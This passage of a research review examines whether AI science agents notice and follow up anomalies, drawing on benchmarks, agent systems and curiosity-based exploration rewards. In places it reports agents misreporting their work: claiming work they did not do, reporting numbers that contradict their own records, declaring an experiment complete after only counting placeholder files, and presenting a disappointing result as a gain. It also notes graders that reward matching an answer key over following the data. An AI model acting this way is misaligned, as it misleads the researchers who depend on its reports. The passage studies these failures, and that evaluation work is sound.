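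In a different trace, the same model failed to register a result at all. It queried a tool for molecules that matched its formula and got a list of 20, which included the right answer. It wrote that it would look through them, but then ran another calculation and guessed one structure after another without using the list.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds won't fix this. In their statistical analysis of which runs succeeded, the AI model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, both of which showed the model everything its tools returned. The result therefore doesn't rule out harm from a scaffold that hides the loss curve or reverts every unsuccessful change. The analysis also covers success at the tasks, not how agents handle odd results.

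### What Agon missed

In *AGON*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) list the failures of Agon, a research system they built. It divides the work among agents with roles such as scientist, coder and auditor, and people write none of the code. In one robotics project, a trained control program didn't touch the object it was supposed to handle in any of 1,280 trial episodes. Every episode was recorded as completing normally, and the system didn't notice the failure.

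Sun and colleagues call this "anomaly blindness" and class it among the failures that no agent in the system can see, so a person has to keep watching for them. They think the system has no internal model of what to expect. Bluffbench suggests otherwise, at least for plots, because the models it tested expected a trend so strongly that they described it even though the plot didn't show it. In the robot project, the reports of normal completion may have matched what the agents expected.

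The system also accepted videos in which objects floated and grippers closed on empty air. The main text treats such videos as evidence that the robot policies had failed. But in an appendix, Agon describes what seem to be the same videos and attributes the problem to the rendering software, saying that the policies had worked correctly. According to the appendix, the researchers spent a day convinced that the experiment had failed. If so, people noticed the anomaly but at first misinterpreted it. Either way, the agents should have noticed that the videos contradicted the success rates.

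In another case, Agon declared an experiment finished and drafted a paper about it, although more than thirty results files contained only placeholders. The auditor had counted the files without opening them. The researchers then gave a single language model the same files and told it only to take over the project and decide the next step. It opened the files and found the problem at once.

That model was no more capable than the agents that had missed the fault, so the division of labour seems to have been responsible, since each agent could assume that another had checked. This is a counterexample to the claim that only the model matters, but it is a single case, reported in the system's own appendix. Sun and colleagues don't count the anomalies their system did notice, so their list can't provide a rate either.

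Agents in the same project also caught real faults. The auditor joined after 22 rounds of work, and by its first report, 19 sets of trials had success rates of zero that nobody had investigated. But finding faults was the auditor's job, and according to the appendix, nearly all of its 105 reports described serious ones, so they gave little indication of which problems mattered.

Some more recent evidence favours the agents. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (October 2026) describes agents that developed a theory and tested it in a physics laboratory. The researchers conclude that the agents could distinguish a prediction that merely agreed with the data from one with enough support, and that they held their own work to that standard. This was a single investigation, and nobody planted faults to see how many the agents would miss.

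Most of the other agents used models from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both InquiTree and the study by Ríos-García and colleagues. It scored 12% on the altered plots, and Claude Fable 5 scored 73% on them nine months later. Newer models might improve as much on the other tests, but Claude Fable 5 scored only 16% on bluffbench2, where the faults were subtle and the session was realistic.

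### Catching an error and valuing an anomaly

Every planted anomaly in these tests is a fault, so the right response is always to distrust it. In Posit's example, an analyst finds that one study site filled in its missing cholesterol values from a fitted line. The analyst marks those values as missing and continues the analysis. An agent that treated everything odd as an error to remove could get a perfect score. It would have been wrong to remove the outlier features that Dettmers's team found, which looked like faulty values but turned out to be essential to the models.

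Suppose an agent trains a network on a table of arithmetic and sees test accuracy jump long after the network has memorised its training data. The agent suspects that test answers have leaked into the training set, reruns the experiment with a fresh split, and sees the jump again. It logs the result as reliable and moves on. It has registered the anomaly and checked it, which is more than most of these tests require. But it hasn't discovered grokking, because it hasn't seen that the jump could matter beyond that table. Merton called an observation "strategic" if it had such wider implications, which finding a gorilla in health data does not.

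Testing whether agents can recognise a strategic anomaly would require real anomalies, some important and some trivial, and a way to know which are which. The famous cases are unsuitable because models have read about them. One method that might help comes from the team that found emergent misalignment, which asked researchers before publication how surprising various possible results would be. Models could rate a similar list, although a result can be surprising without being important.

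For now, people mostly judge which results are worth attention. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the research questions of two existing papers. They didn't substantively answer either question, but one agent produced a counterintuitive result that might be interesting. The original papers' authors, not the agents, assessed which findings were worth attention.

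## Whether AI agents pursue what they have registered

An agent can write in its trace that a result looks wrong and then carry on as if the result were fine, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the isopropyl ester. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens by changing the evidence in biological datasets and checking whether the agents' answers changed in response.

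### Noticing without acting

They used 18 multiple-choice questions about published single-cell studies, which record how active each gene is in each cell of a tissue sample. One question asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and the data support it because PECAM1 stands out most in those cells among the four genes.

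The agents worked on the original data and on edited versions. One edit only shuffled the data and renamed the samples, and the agents' answers hardly changed. Another removed the evidence, in this case by deleting PECAM1 from the file. A third reversed the evidence by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, so that PAX7 looked like the endothelial gene.

With PECAM1 deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting". These are the answers from all 16 runs on this question, by agents built on five models:

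| Data | Answer the data support | Runs that answered PECAM1 | Runs that answered PAX7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | 16 | 0 |
| PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 | 0 |
| PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 11 | 5 |

The benchmark's answer key lists PECAM1 as correct regardless of the data, so after the swap its scoring program gave full marks to the 11 runs that ignored the data and zero to the 5 that followed them.

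Zhang and Li found 22 questions that the data could settle, but dropped four because the original data didn't support the official answer. Even without any tampering, an agent that trusted the data on those four would have lost marks on the ordinary benchmark.

Across the 18 questions, the Claude agents scored 95% with the data and 83% when they got only the question and some background. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that an agent used the data. The researchers' stricter measure gives credit only to a run that meets three conditions:

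1. The agent answers correctly on the original data.
2. When the evidence is missing, it changes its answer or states that the data can't decide.
3. When the evidence is reversed, it switches to the answer the data now support.

By this measure the score fell from 95% to 41%. When the evidence was missing, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to decide, and in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. They had usually looked into the problem first. The median run took 49 seconds instead of 30, and the extra analysis mostly confirmed that the gene or group of cells was missing.

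To find out whether the agents' prior knowledge was responsible, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions. The Claude agents' results changed as follows:

| | Real gene names | Hidden gene names |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Met all three conditions | 39% | 69% |

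The agents could clearly do the analysis, since their accuracy with data barely dropped. But when they recognised the genes, they often relied on what they had learned in training rather than the data. Models had the same difficulty with the altered plots in bluffbench, and read them much better when the labels were meaningless.

Keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. In one reversed dataset, Claude Sonnet 5 found the gene RHO most active in the eye's cone cells, concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated", and answered rod cells from general knowledge. The diagnosis was accurate, because the experimenters had moved the values. The experimenters object that agents apply such doubts selectively, to evidence that contradicts the expected answer. In most runs that kept the original answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. Even when the reversed data showed something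 biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells, agents followed them only 67% of the time.

The format of the questions also explains much of the result with missing evidence. An agent that had to pick one of four genes could reasonably pick the one it hadn't ruled out. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never when the data were intact. The share of credit they earned for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. The new option made less difference when the evidence was reversed, because those data did support an answer.

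A language model that graded the agents' whole analysis did no better than the scoring program when it had the answer key. Given one run that followed the reversed data and one that ignored them, it chose the latter nearly nine times in ten. Its choices mostly reversed when its instructions said that matching the key wasn't enough. Training or selecting agents on scores from a fixed key may therefore teach them to disregard anomalies.

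### Six days on an open question

The gene questions take an agent less than a minute, which leaves it little time to pursue anything it notices. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents much longer. In their method, which they call shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors review its answer as they would a conference submission.

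Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit and more money for GPUs. One had to find out whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted separately by changing its weights. The other had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate, before anyone knows the right answers.

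The agents did all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both papers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches, discarded them all within 14 hours, and never changed course in the 110 hours left before the original deadline. It wrote a paper arguing that the model's inner workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, agreed from experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but called its general conclusion "a huge leap".

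A good idea can easily fail a quick test. Suppose one of the six approaches would have worked, and a small experiment had a 40% chance of showing it. An agent that tried each approach once would discard the good one 60% of the time. With three independent tests of each, the risk would fall to 0.6³, or about 22%. At its original pace, the agent had time to repeat the whole set seven times. But repetition wouldn't have helped if every test had the same flaw, and this agent relied mostly on data it had artificially altered.

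The personality agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it committed too early to the first, which gave some positive results. It ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

Each agent could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. According to David Africa, an author of the original personality paper, each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it was left with a narrower and duller one.

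The personality agent did find one surprising result. It trained a model on only the style of the harmful answers that cause emergent misalignment, and the model didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. Africa thought this was significant because it went against expectations, and knew of no public paper that reported it. But the agent's own reviewer called it "close to definitional" that training on a harmless tone produced no harmful actions.

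Africa also suspected that the agent failed to produce misalignment, which is hard to produce anyway, largely because it used small, home-made training sets. The agent repeated its negative result on models of several sizes and from two makers, but it did not test altered data, which mattered more here. The surprise may therefore still be an artefact.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written both. The researchers disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They repeated the alarm project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's coding software. It spent all $3,000 of its model credit in just over two days, mostly by moving from one hypothesis to the next, whereas the first two agents had spent less than half of theirs. It found a dataset with a real shift, but it made no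 new contribution either.

### Reporting a shortfall instead of fixing it

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar reluctance to start again. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their papers and listed what a successful follow-up must achieve. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit. If an agent stopped before its work was complete, the scaffold restarted it, for up to five rounds.

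None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. That sounds worse than it is, because the main score is all-or-nothing, like the exact-match scores that made some abilities seem to emerge suddenly. The best agent, GPT-6-Astra, satisfied 84% of the conditions specific to each project. If a project had 20 such conditions and the agent met each independently with that probability, it would meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. (GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, which may have helped its own score.)

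The failures of honesty are harder to excuse. In 68 papers the agent claimed work it hadn't done, and in 85 it reported numbers that didn't match its own records. GPT-6-Astra did much better than most, passing every honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the traces by hand. In 34 they found what they call insufficient backtracking, where an agent recognises that it has missed a requirement but reports the shortfall or accepts a poor solution instead of fixing it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's new method beat the standard one when trained on 80% of the data but lost to it when trained on all of it. The agent made substantial attempts to improve the method, then acknowledged that the method also needed too many examples and did worse on all three materials chosen to test whether it generalised. It then wrote the paper, and its final check covered only whether the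 experimental records were complete. The reversal with more data might have been worth explaining in its own right.

More time doesn't seem to solve this. Among projects by the same agent, longer runs met no larger a share of the conditions than shorter ones. An agent can spend many hours on a project without reconsidering its approach.

### Rules that keep agents on a question

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to keep agents from retreating early by changing their working conditions. They think agents without a score drift towards questions that are easy to investigate and then justify them as important. They call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is best.

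Their system, Station, contains six agents that run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments, exchange messages and publish papers for one another. Time passes in ticks, with one response from each agent per tick, and a run lasts 300 ticks. Two rules encourage persistence:

- **Commitment.** Each experienced agent submits a research proposal to a supervisor, which is another agent, and promises to work on it for at least 60 ticks. The supervisor may not suggest topics or run experiments. Its instructions are to refuse almost every request to change direction early, and to tell the agent to debug or try another version of the same idea.
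- **Reflection.** Every 50 ticks, each agent stops and reviews its own work in the role of an outside human expert. The prompt might ask whether it gave up a method after a few failed experiments without understanding why they failed, or whether it is making endless small variations on one idea.

To test Station, the researchers gave it the main questions of three recent conference papers, but not the findings, and turned off internet access. They had already divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings, and they counted a finding as recovered only if Station's final report stated it and supported it with evidence. They compared Station with the second version of The AI Scientist and with OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that directed a team of other agents in this test. Both had at least as much experiment time as Station.

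| Question | Station | Codex | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs follow a simpler pattern? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks remember the order of events? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's agents often asked deeper questions about their first results, while the other systems mostly kept describing the first thing they found. But Station did less well on findings that required several steps. On the game-playing network, it recovered 99% of the findings about where the network represents its future moves, compared with 60% of those about changing the network's plans by altering these representations. It never discovered that the network plans forwards from the boxes it has to push while also planning backwards from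 their targets.

When Du and Chung removed both rules, recovery on the game-playing task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and average project length fell from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. The agents also became less likely to build on earlier results. This suggests that the rules help, but they account for only about a quarter of Station's lead over Codex on that task. Du and Chung acknowledge that the two systems differ in their mix of models and in their workflow, so they can't say what produced the rest. They removed the two rules together, so it is unclear whether both were necessary.

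Long persistence may matter less than one would expect from the rules. Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings on average after 100 ticks, and the remaining 200 ticks added almost nothing to the score.

The models might have seen some of the findings in training, since one of the papers came out in April 2025 and some of the models have later cut-off dates. Memory alone can't explain the scores, because a report also needed experimental evidence and the competing systems used some of the same models.

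The commitment rule applies to whatever an agent has proposed, and many proposals were bad. A coauthor of the paper on the game-playing network rated 24 proposals that didn't overlap with its findings. He or she gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, commenting that they concentrated on minor details. These ratings are one person's opinion, and they exclude the proposals that had led to the published findings. Still, an agent that spends 60 ticks on a trivial question has followed through on its proposal but discovered little.

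### An unexpected curve

Station's clearest example of pursuit concerns subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from unrelated numbers. This time there was no finished paper for the agents to recover. The researchers gave them a short introduction and some general suggestions, such as varying the training settings.

The agents found that a preference for cats transferred better as the LoRA rank increased, up to a point, and then transferred worse. Du and Chung call this surprising, since a higher rank gives training more numbers to adjust. The agents analyzed the successful students and found that a few directions of change in the network's early layers carried most of the preference. They also tried to fix transfer at the high ranks where it had failed by training only the early layers.

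The remedy worked. Du and Chung then tested it on four more animals. These are the shares of answers that named the teacher's favourite at rank 128:

| Animal | Before training | All 28 layers trained | First 14 layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5.7% | 4.4% | 30.2% |
| Eagle | 1.1% | 2.8% | 64.8% |
| Owl | 0.3% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Bear | 7.1% | 9.2% | 33.7% |
| Dragonfly | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.0% |

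Nief and colleagues had independently found the same rise and fall, and the importance of a few early directions, but as far as Du and Chung know, the remedy is new. The agents followed up a surprising result with experiments on its cause, and found a way to restore the transfer where it had failed. This is much closer to a full discovery than anything in the shadow evaluations.

The anomaly was less general than it looked. In the July 2026 experiments described earlier, the rise and fall disappeared once each rank had its own learning rate and enough data. Nobody has yet worked out how the choice of layers interacts with those settings, so later layers might not interfere under better conditions. The researchers also selected this case by searching the agents' output by hand for promising findings, so it shows that agents can follow up a surprise but not how often they do.

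The researchers picked out another finding in the same way, from a run on models that describe images incorrectly. The agents found that halving the output of one component in the last two layers raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same model improved by only 0.8 percentage points, though one of the three other models tested gained more than 12 points.

### A society of 936 agents

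*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the broadest evidence, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. People chose the topics and supplied the hardware but weren't supposed to write code or edit the papers.

Many agents acted on doubts about their own results. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their claims before publication, making 32 corrections in all. In another case, an agent serving as the journal's editor warned about mismatches between other authors' code and claims. Less than two minutes later, an agent checked its own submission, found that test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer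 statistically significant.

The agents checked well when they ran or read the code, but badly when they read only the paper. Referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Such an objection therefore multiplies the odds that a draft is faulty by only 1.1, which makes it almost no evidence of a flaw.

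They were also poor at interpreting what they had found. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. The alarm agent made much the same error, which hinders discovery because it gives an agent a reason to stop looking. In one study, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. They had noticed something odd but pursued it without checking whether it was an artefact.

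Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. Both claims need qualifying. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies against similar human preprints on a ten-point scale, without knowing who had written them. The agents' studies scored about two points higher on rigour, while the human papers scored only 0.39 points higher on novelty and 0.30 on significance. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Ratings of studies from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from those of the human papers.

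The gap looks much wider in continual learning, the study of how models learn new things without forgetting old ones. Of 166 human papers on the subject, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. Among the human papers, 76% included a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. This comparison favours people, because the human papers had all been through selection by major conferences, which look for novelty, and the agents' studies had not. But a difference in approach is plausible, because most of the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built and proposed no solution. Where people and agents asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

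The agents rarely built on one another's findings either. Citation chains between their studies were not longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

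## Making surprise part of an agent's goal

An agent in a keep-or-revert loop gets no credit for an odd result that leaves its score unchanged. One remedy is to score the agent on surprise, which requires a way to measure it.

Bayesian surprise is how far a piece of evidence moves a belief. Itti and Baldi (2009), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure it as the divergence between the belief after the evidence and the belief before. For a yes-or-no claim that an observer gives probability p before and q after, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard choice, is

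surprise = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If the belief moves from 10% to 90%, this is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) = 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76 nats. The same final belief is much less surprising to someone who started closer to it:

| Belief before | Belief after | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 nats |
| 50% | 90% | 0.37 nats |
| 80% | 90% | 0.04 nats |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

An improbable observation isn't necessarily surprising in this sense. Suppose a television shows static, and you don't know whether the aerial or the station has failed. Any exact pattern of 100 black and white dots has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ under either explanation, so seeing it doesn't change how likely you think each explanation is, and the Bayesian surprise is zero. *Novelty or Surprise?* makes the same point about any data that are equally unlikely under every model the observer has. This is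 sensible for static but a problem for discovery, because an anomaly that fits none of the observer's explanations may also produce little surprise, unless the observer includes "none of these" as an option.

### Curiosity and the noisy television

Long before language models ran experiments, researchers in reinforcement learning rewarded agents for meeting things they couldn't predict. In a typical version, the agent's model predicts what it will see after its next action, and the reward is the size of the error:

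r = ‖ f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁) ‖²

Here xₜ is what the agent sees, aₜ is its action, f is the prediction, and φ is a network that condenses the next view into a shorter list of numbers. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used this formula as the only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. With the better choice of φ, the agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although its reward did not include the score. It also learned to avoid dying, because death sent it back to the start of the game, which it could already predict.

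The reward fails when something can never be predicted. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict how each leaf will move, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching. Researchers usually call this the noisy-TV problem, after a maze containing a television that shows random pictures. An agent that finds the television can stand still and collect reward forever.

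Researchers have proposed several remedies. The 2017 paper's method predicted only the things an agent can control or that can affect it, which rules out the leaves. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this method failed once the agent had a television's remote control, because its own actions then produced the random pictures. Random network distillation has the agent predict a second, fixed network's output for each view, rather than what happens next, and rewards it for views where it can't yet predict that output. According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), an agent whose curiosity reward ignores a television that flips between a few preset images can still be trapped by one with an endless supply of new images.

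The oldest proposal, from Schmidhuber in 1991, is to reward an agent for learning progress, the fall in its prediction error, instead of for the error itself. In principle, the agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its predictions of static never improve. In practice, progress is hard to measure. Suppose a model predicts a die roll as 3.5 and the die shows 6. One training update moves the prediction to 3.6, and the squared error on that roll falls from 6.25 to 5.76. The next roll is a 1, and another update moves the prediction back to 3.5, which reduces the error on that roll from 6.76 to 6.25. Both updates look like progress even though the model has learned nothing.

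*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found this effect in a simulated world with noisy regions. An agent rewarded for one-step progress ended with an average prediction error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random, though the ranges overlapped. The paper's own method, which rewards improvement in the cumulative error, brought the error below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than the one-step method. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which also rewards improvement in the agent's model, still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

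### AutoDiscovery

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, applied Bayesian surprise to research by a language model. Their system gets a dataset and a description of it, but no research question. It then repeats these steps:

1. One agent proposes an experiment on the data, and another states a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
2. The system asks the language model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true, without showing it any results.
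3. Other agents write the code, run it and review the output.
4. The system asks the model another 30 times, now with the results in the prompt.
5. It calculates the surprise and uses it to decide where to look next.

The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random, and the share of "true" answers serves as its degree of belief. If k of the n answers are "true" before the experiment and m of n after it, the two average beliefs are

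before = (1 + k) / (2 + n)

after = (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n)

The second formula includes the first set of answers because the model's later answers tend not to reflect its earlier belief. In a later test, GPT-4o's initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it read 25 statements for the claim and 25 against, its new answers alone averaged 0.51, as if it had no prior belief. Combining both sets of answers gave 0.74.

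In the 2025 version, a hypothesis counted as a surprise only if the average belief crossed 0.5 or moved to or from it. This rule can give strange results:

| "True" before | "True" after | Belief before | Belief after | Counts as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 14 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 0.47 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 1 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0.06 | 0.47 | No |

The third case has the largest change in belief but receives no reward. In February 2026 the team replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in average belief. They also let the model answer on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

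The hypotheses form a tree, in which each new one builds on the experiments above it. To choose a branch, the system gives each one the score

(surprises in the branch / visits) + C · √(2 · ln(visits to parent) / visits)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches the system has hardly tried. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 25 visits. A branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97, and one with 1 surprise in 5 visits scores 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the system tries the second branch.

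The team ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods, such as always following the most surprising branch, and came first on 17 datasets. All the methods used the same agents and the same reward, so the comparison shows that the tree search is good at finding surprises but doesn't test whether surprise is a good thing to search for. With a newer reasoning model, o4-mini, the tree search did no better than always following the best branch.

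The evidence that surprise is a useful target comes from human judgments of 1,620 hypotheses, each rated by three people. The hypotheses came from searches with four different rewards. For three of the rewards, the system simply asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Reward for the search | Surprised the raters | Interest (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
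| Bayesian surprise | 67% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says "surprising" | 11% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says "interesting" | 15% | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says "useful" | 21% | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in a model's beliefs thus worked far better than asking the model what is surprising. The paper calls the raters domain experts. They were recruited through an online platform and had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical or scientific subject, but some said they knew little about the dataset. Among the raters who knew the dataset best, the figure was 62%.

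The Allen Institute for AI has offered a hosted version since February 2026. Majumder and Agarwal (2025) report in *AutoDS*, an announcement they later updated, that researchers in fields from cancer genomics to marine ecology use it.

### Surprising, true and important

Searching for surprise produced hypotheses that surprised people, but the last two columns of the table show that people found them no more interesting or useful than the others. The raters liked nearly everything, so they may have been too generous for the scores to show a difference. Still, nothing in the study suggests that the surprising findings were more important.

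The surprising results may not be true either. The survey asked how strongly each rater believed a hypothesis, so a rater apparently counted as surprised when that belief conflicted with the system's result, whether or not the result was right. The team checked 175 experiments and judged that about 98% of the programs faithfully carried out the plan, but a correct program can still find a pattern that is there by chance.

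Searching for surprise selects for such accidents. Suppose a system tests 500 relationships that the model predicts don't exist, and 20 of them are real. If the tests detect 80% of the real ones and give a false alarm for 5% of the rest, they report 16 real relationships and 24 false ones. All 40 count as surprising because they contradict the model's predictions, but 60% of them are false. Results that confirmed the model's predictions would be right more often but earn no reward.

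AutoDiscovery's surprises were more often shifts from belief to disbelief. These can be misleading, because a small dataset can fail to show an effect that exists. One example in the paper uses data on only 80 brain donors. Treating a failure to find an effect as a refutation was a common mistake among the society of 936 agents.

AutoDiscovery also got credit for the same surprise more than once. A curiosity agent's prediction model keeps training, so familiar things stop producing reward. AutoDiscovery, however, asked for each prior belief without mentioning earlier findings. If it found, against expectation, that heavier people in a survey save more, the same claim about heavier men would count as surprising again.

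Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happened. When they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief, 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared, for a net drop of about 37%. Experts judged that earlier findings already largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

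Giving the search the corrected reward made almost no difference. Changing which hypotheses the system tried helped more. The team skipped hypotheses if earlier findings had already shifted the model's belief in them by more than 0.2, removed duplicates, and favoured hypotheses unlike those already tested. These changes produced about 31% more surprises by the stricter measure, though removing duplicates alone accounted for about half of the gain. The team warn that the new search may also suppress hypotheses that should be revisited because the evidence about them conflicts. That would be a serious drawback, since anomalies often take the form of conflicting evidence.

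### Fixing the prediction first

An agent can commit to an expectation without being rewarded for surprise. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built a research loop in which every experiment has a card. Before training starts, the agents write down the expected result and what would falsify it, and they can't change either afterwards. The outcome goes on the same card, followed by an analysis and the next open question. This makes it harder to present a disappointing result as a success, the way The AI Scientist did with its "3.3% improvement".

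Agents in the loop studied how a simulated four-legged robot learns to cross a field of obstacles. The researchers also gave them kkanbu, a queryable record of one researcher's taste, stored as linked notes on that person's values and ways of reasoning. Agents consulted it when choosing what to read, test or analyse next. To test its effect, the researchers ran the loop on the same 11 lines of research with and without kkanbu.

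The agents marked their own prediction as false in 20 of 27 completed experiments with kkanbu and 19 of 27 without it. In one case the score rose by 2.6 points, but the agent still recorded a failure on the card because it had predicted a rise of at least 3.

The best trained robot came from following up two failed predictions without kkanbu. The first change made the robot's behaviour more consistent, as intended, but did so by making the robot less sensitive to obstacles. The second gave the network more capacity and more incentive to react, and it also failed. A keep-or-revert loop would have logged both failures and discarded them. The agents instead examined the program whose behaviour the robot was copying and found that the program's sideways speed was exactly zero in all 8.65 million recorded moments. They rewrote it to brake and sidestep, and the robot's score rose to 91.0, from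 78.7 at the start of the project.

The taste record changed what the agents tried but didn't improve scores overall. Five experiments with kkanbu adjusted a robot's behaviour after training, while none of the 34 without it did. One of the five added a filter that blocks movements likely to end in a collision. It raised a trained robot's score from 87.5 to 92.4, though the agents had chosen the filter's setting using the test conditions. Agents with kkanbu also carried lessons from one line of research to another. Without it, agents on about seven lines separately worked out that the copied program was at fault before anyone acted on it.

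A different person ran each version, so some of these differences may be due to the operator. The researchers credit the cards and the strict division of labour with stopping the drift towards small refinements that they had seen in an earlier loop, but they didn't test this by removing either one.

### Tying beliefs to evidence

A card holds a prediction about one experiment, but a belief may depend on many experiments. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) propose the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. The protocol keeps a permanent record of every hypothesis and the probability the agent gives it. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and, if the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, certifying that the result is trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above, and refuted only at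 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it has to shelve it and give a reason. Station's reflection rule also made agents reconsider, but at fixed intervals rather than after each piece of evidence.

They tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atoms favors, and why. For comparison, they ran the same language model, GPT-5.5, with the same scientific tools but a conventional cycle of planning, acting and replanning. This planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and 0% on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the agent updated its beliefs immediately after 78% of the stretches in which it recorded evidence.

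The 0% may understate how often the planning agent updated its beliefs. The protocol has a command for updating a belief, and each effective use counted as an update. The planning agent had no such command, so its updates counted only if it wrote out the changed belief in its text. There were also only three runs of each kind.

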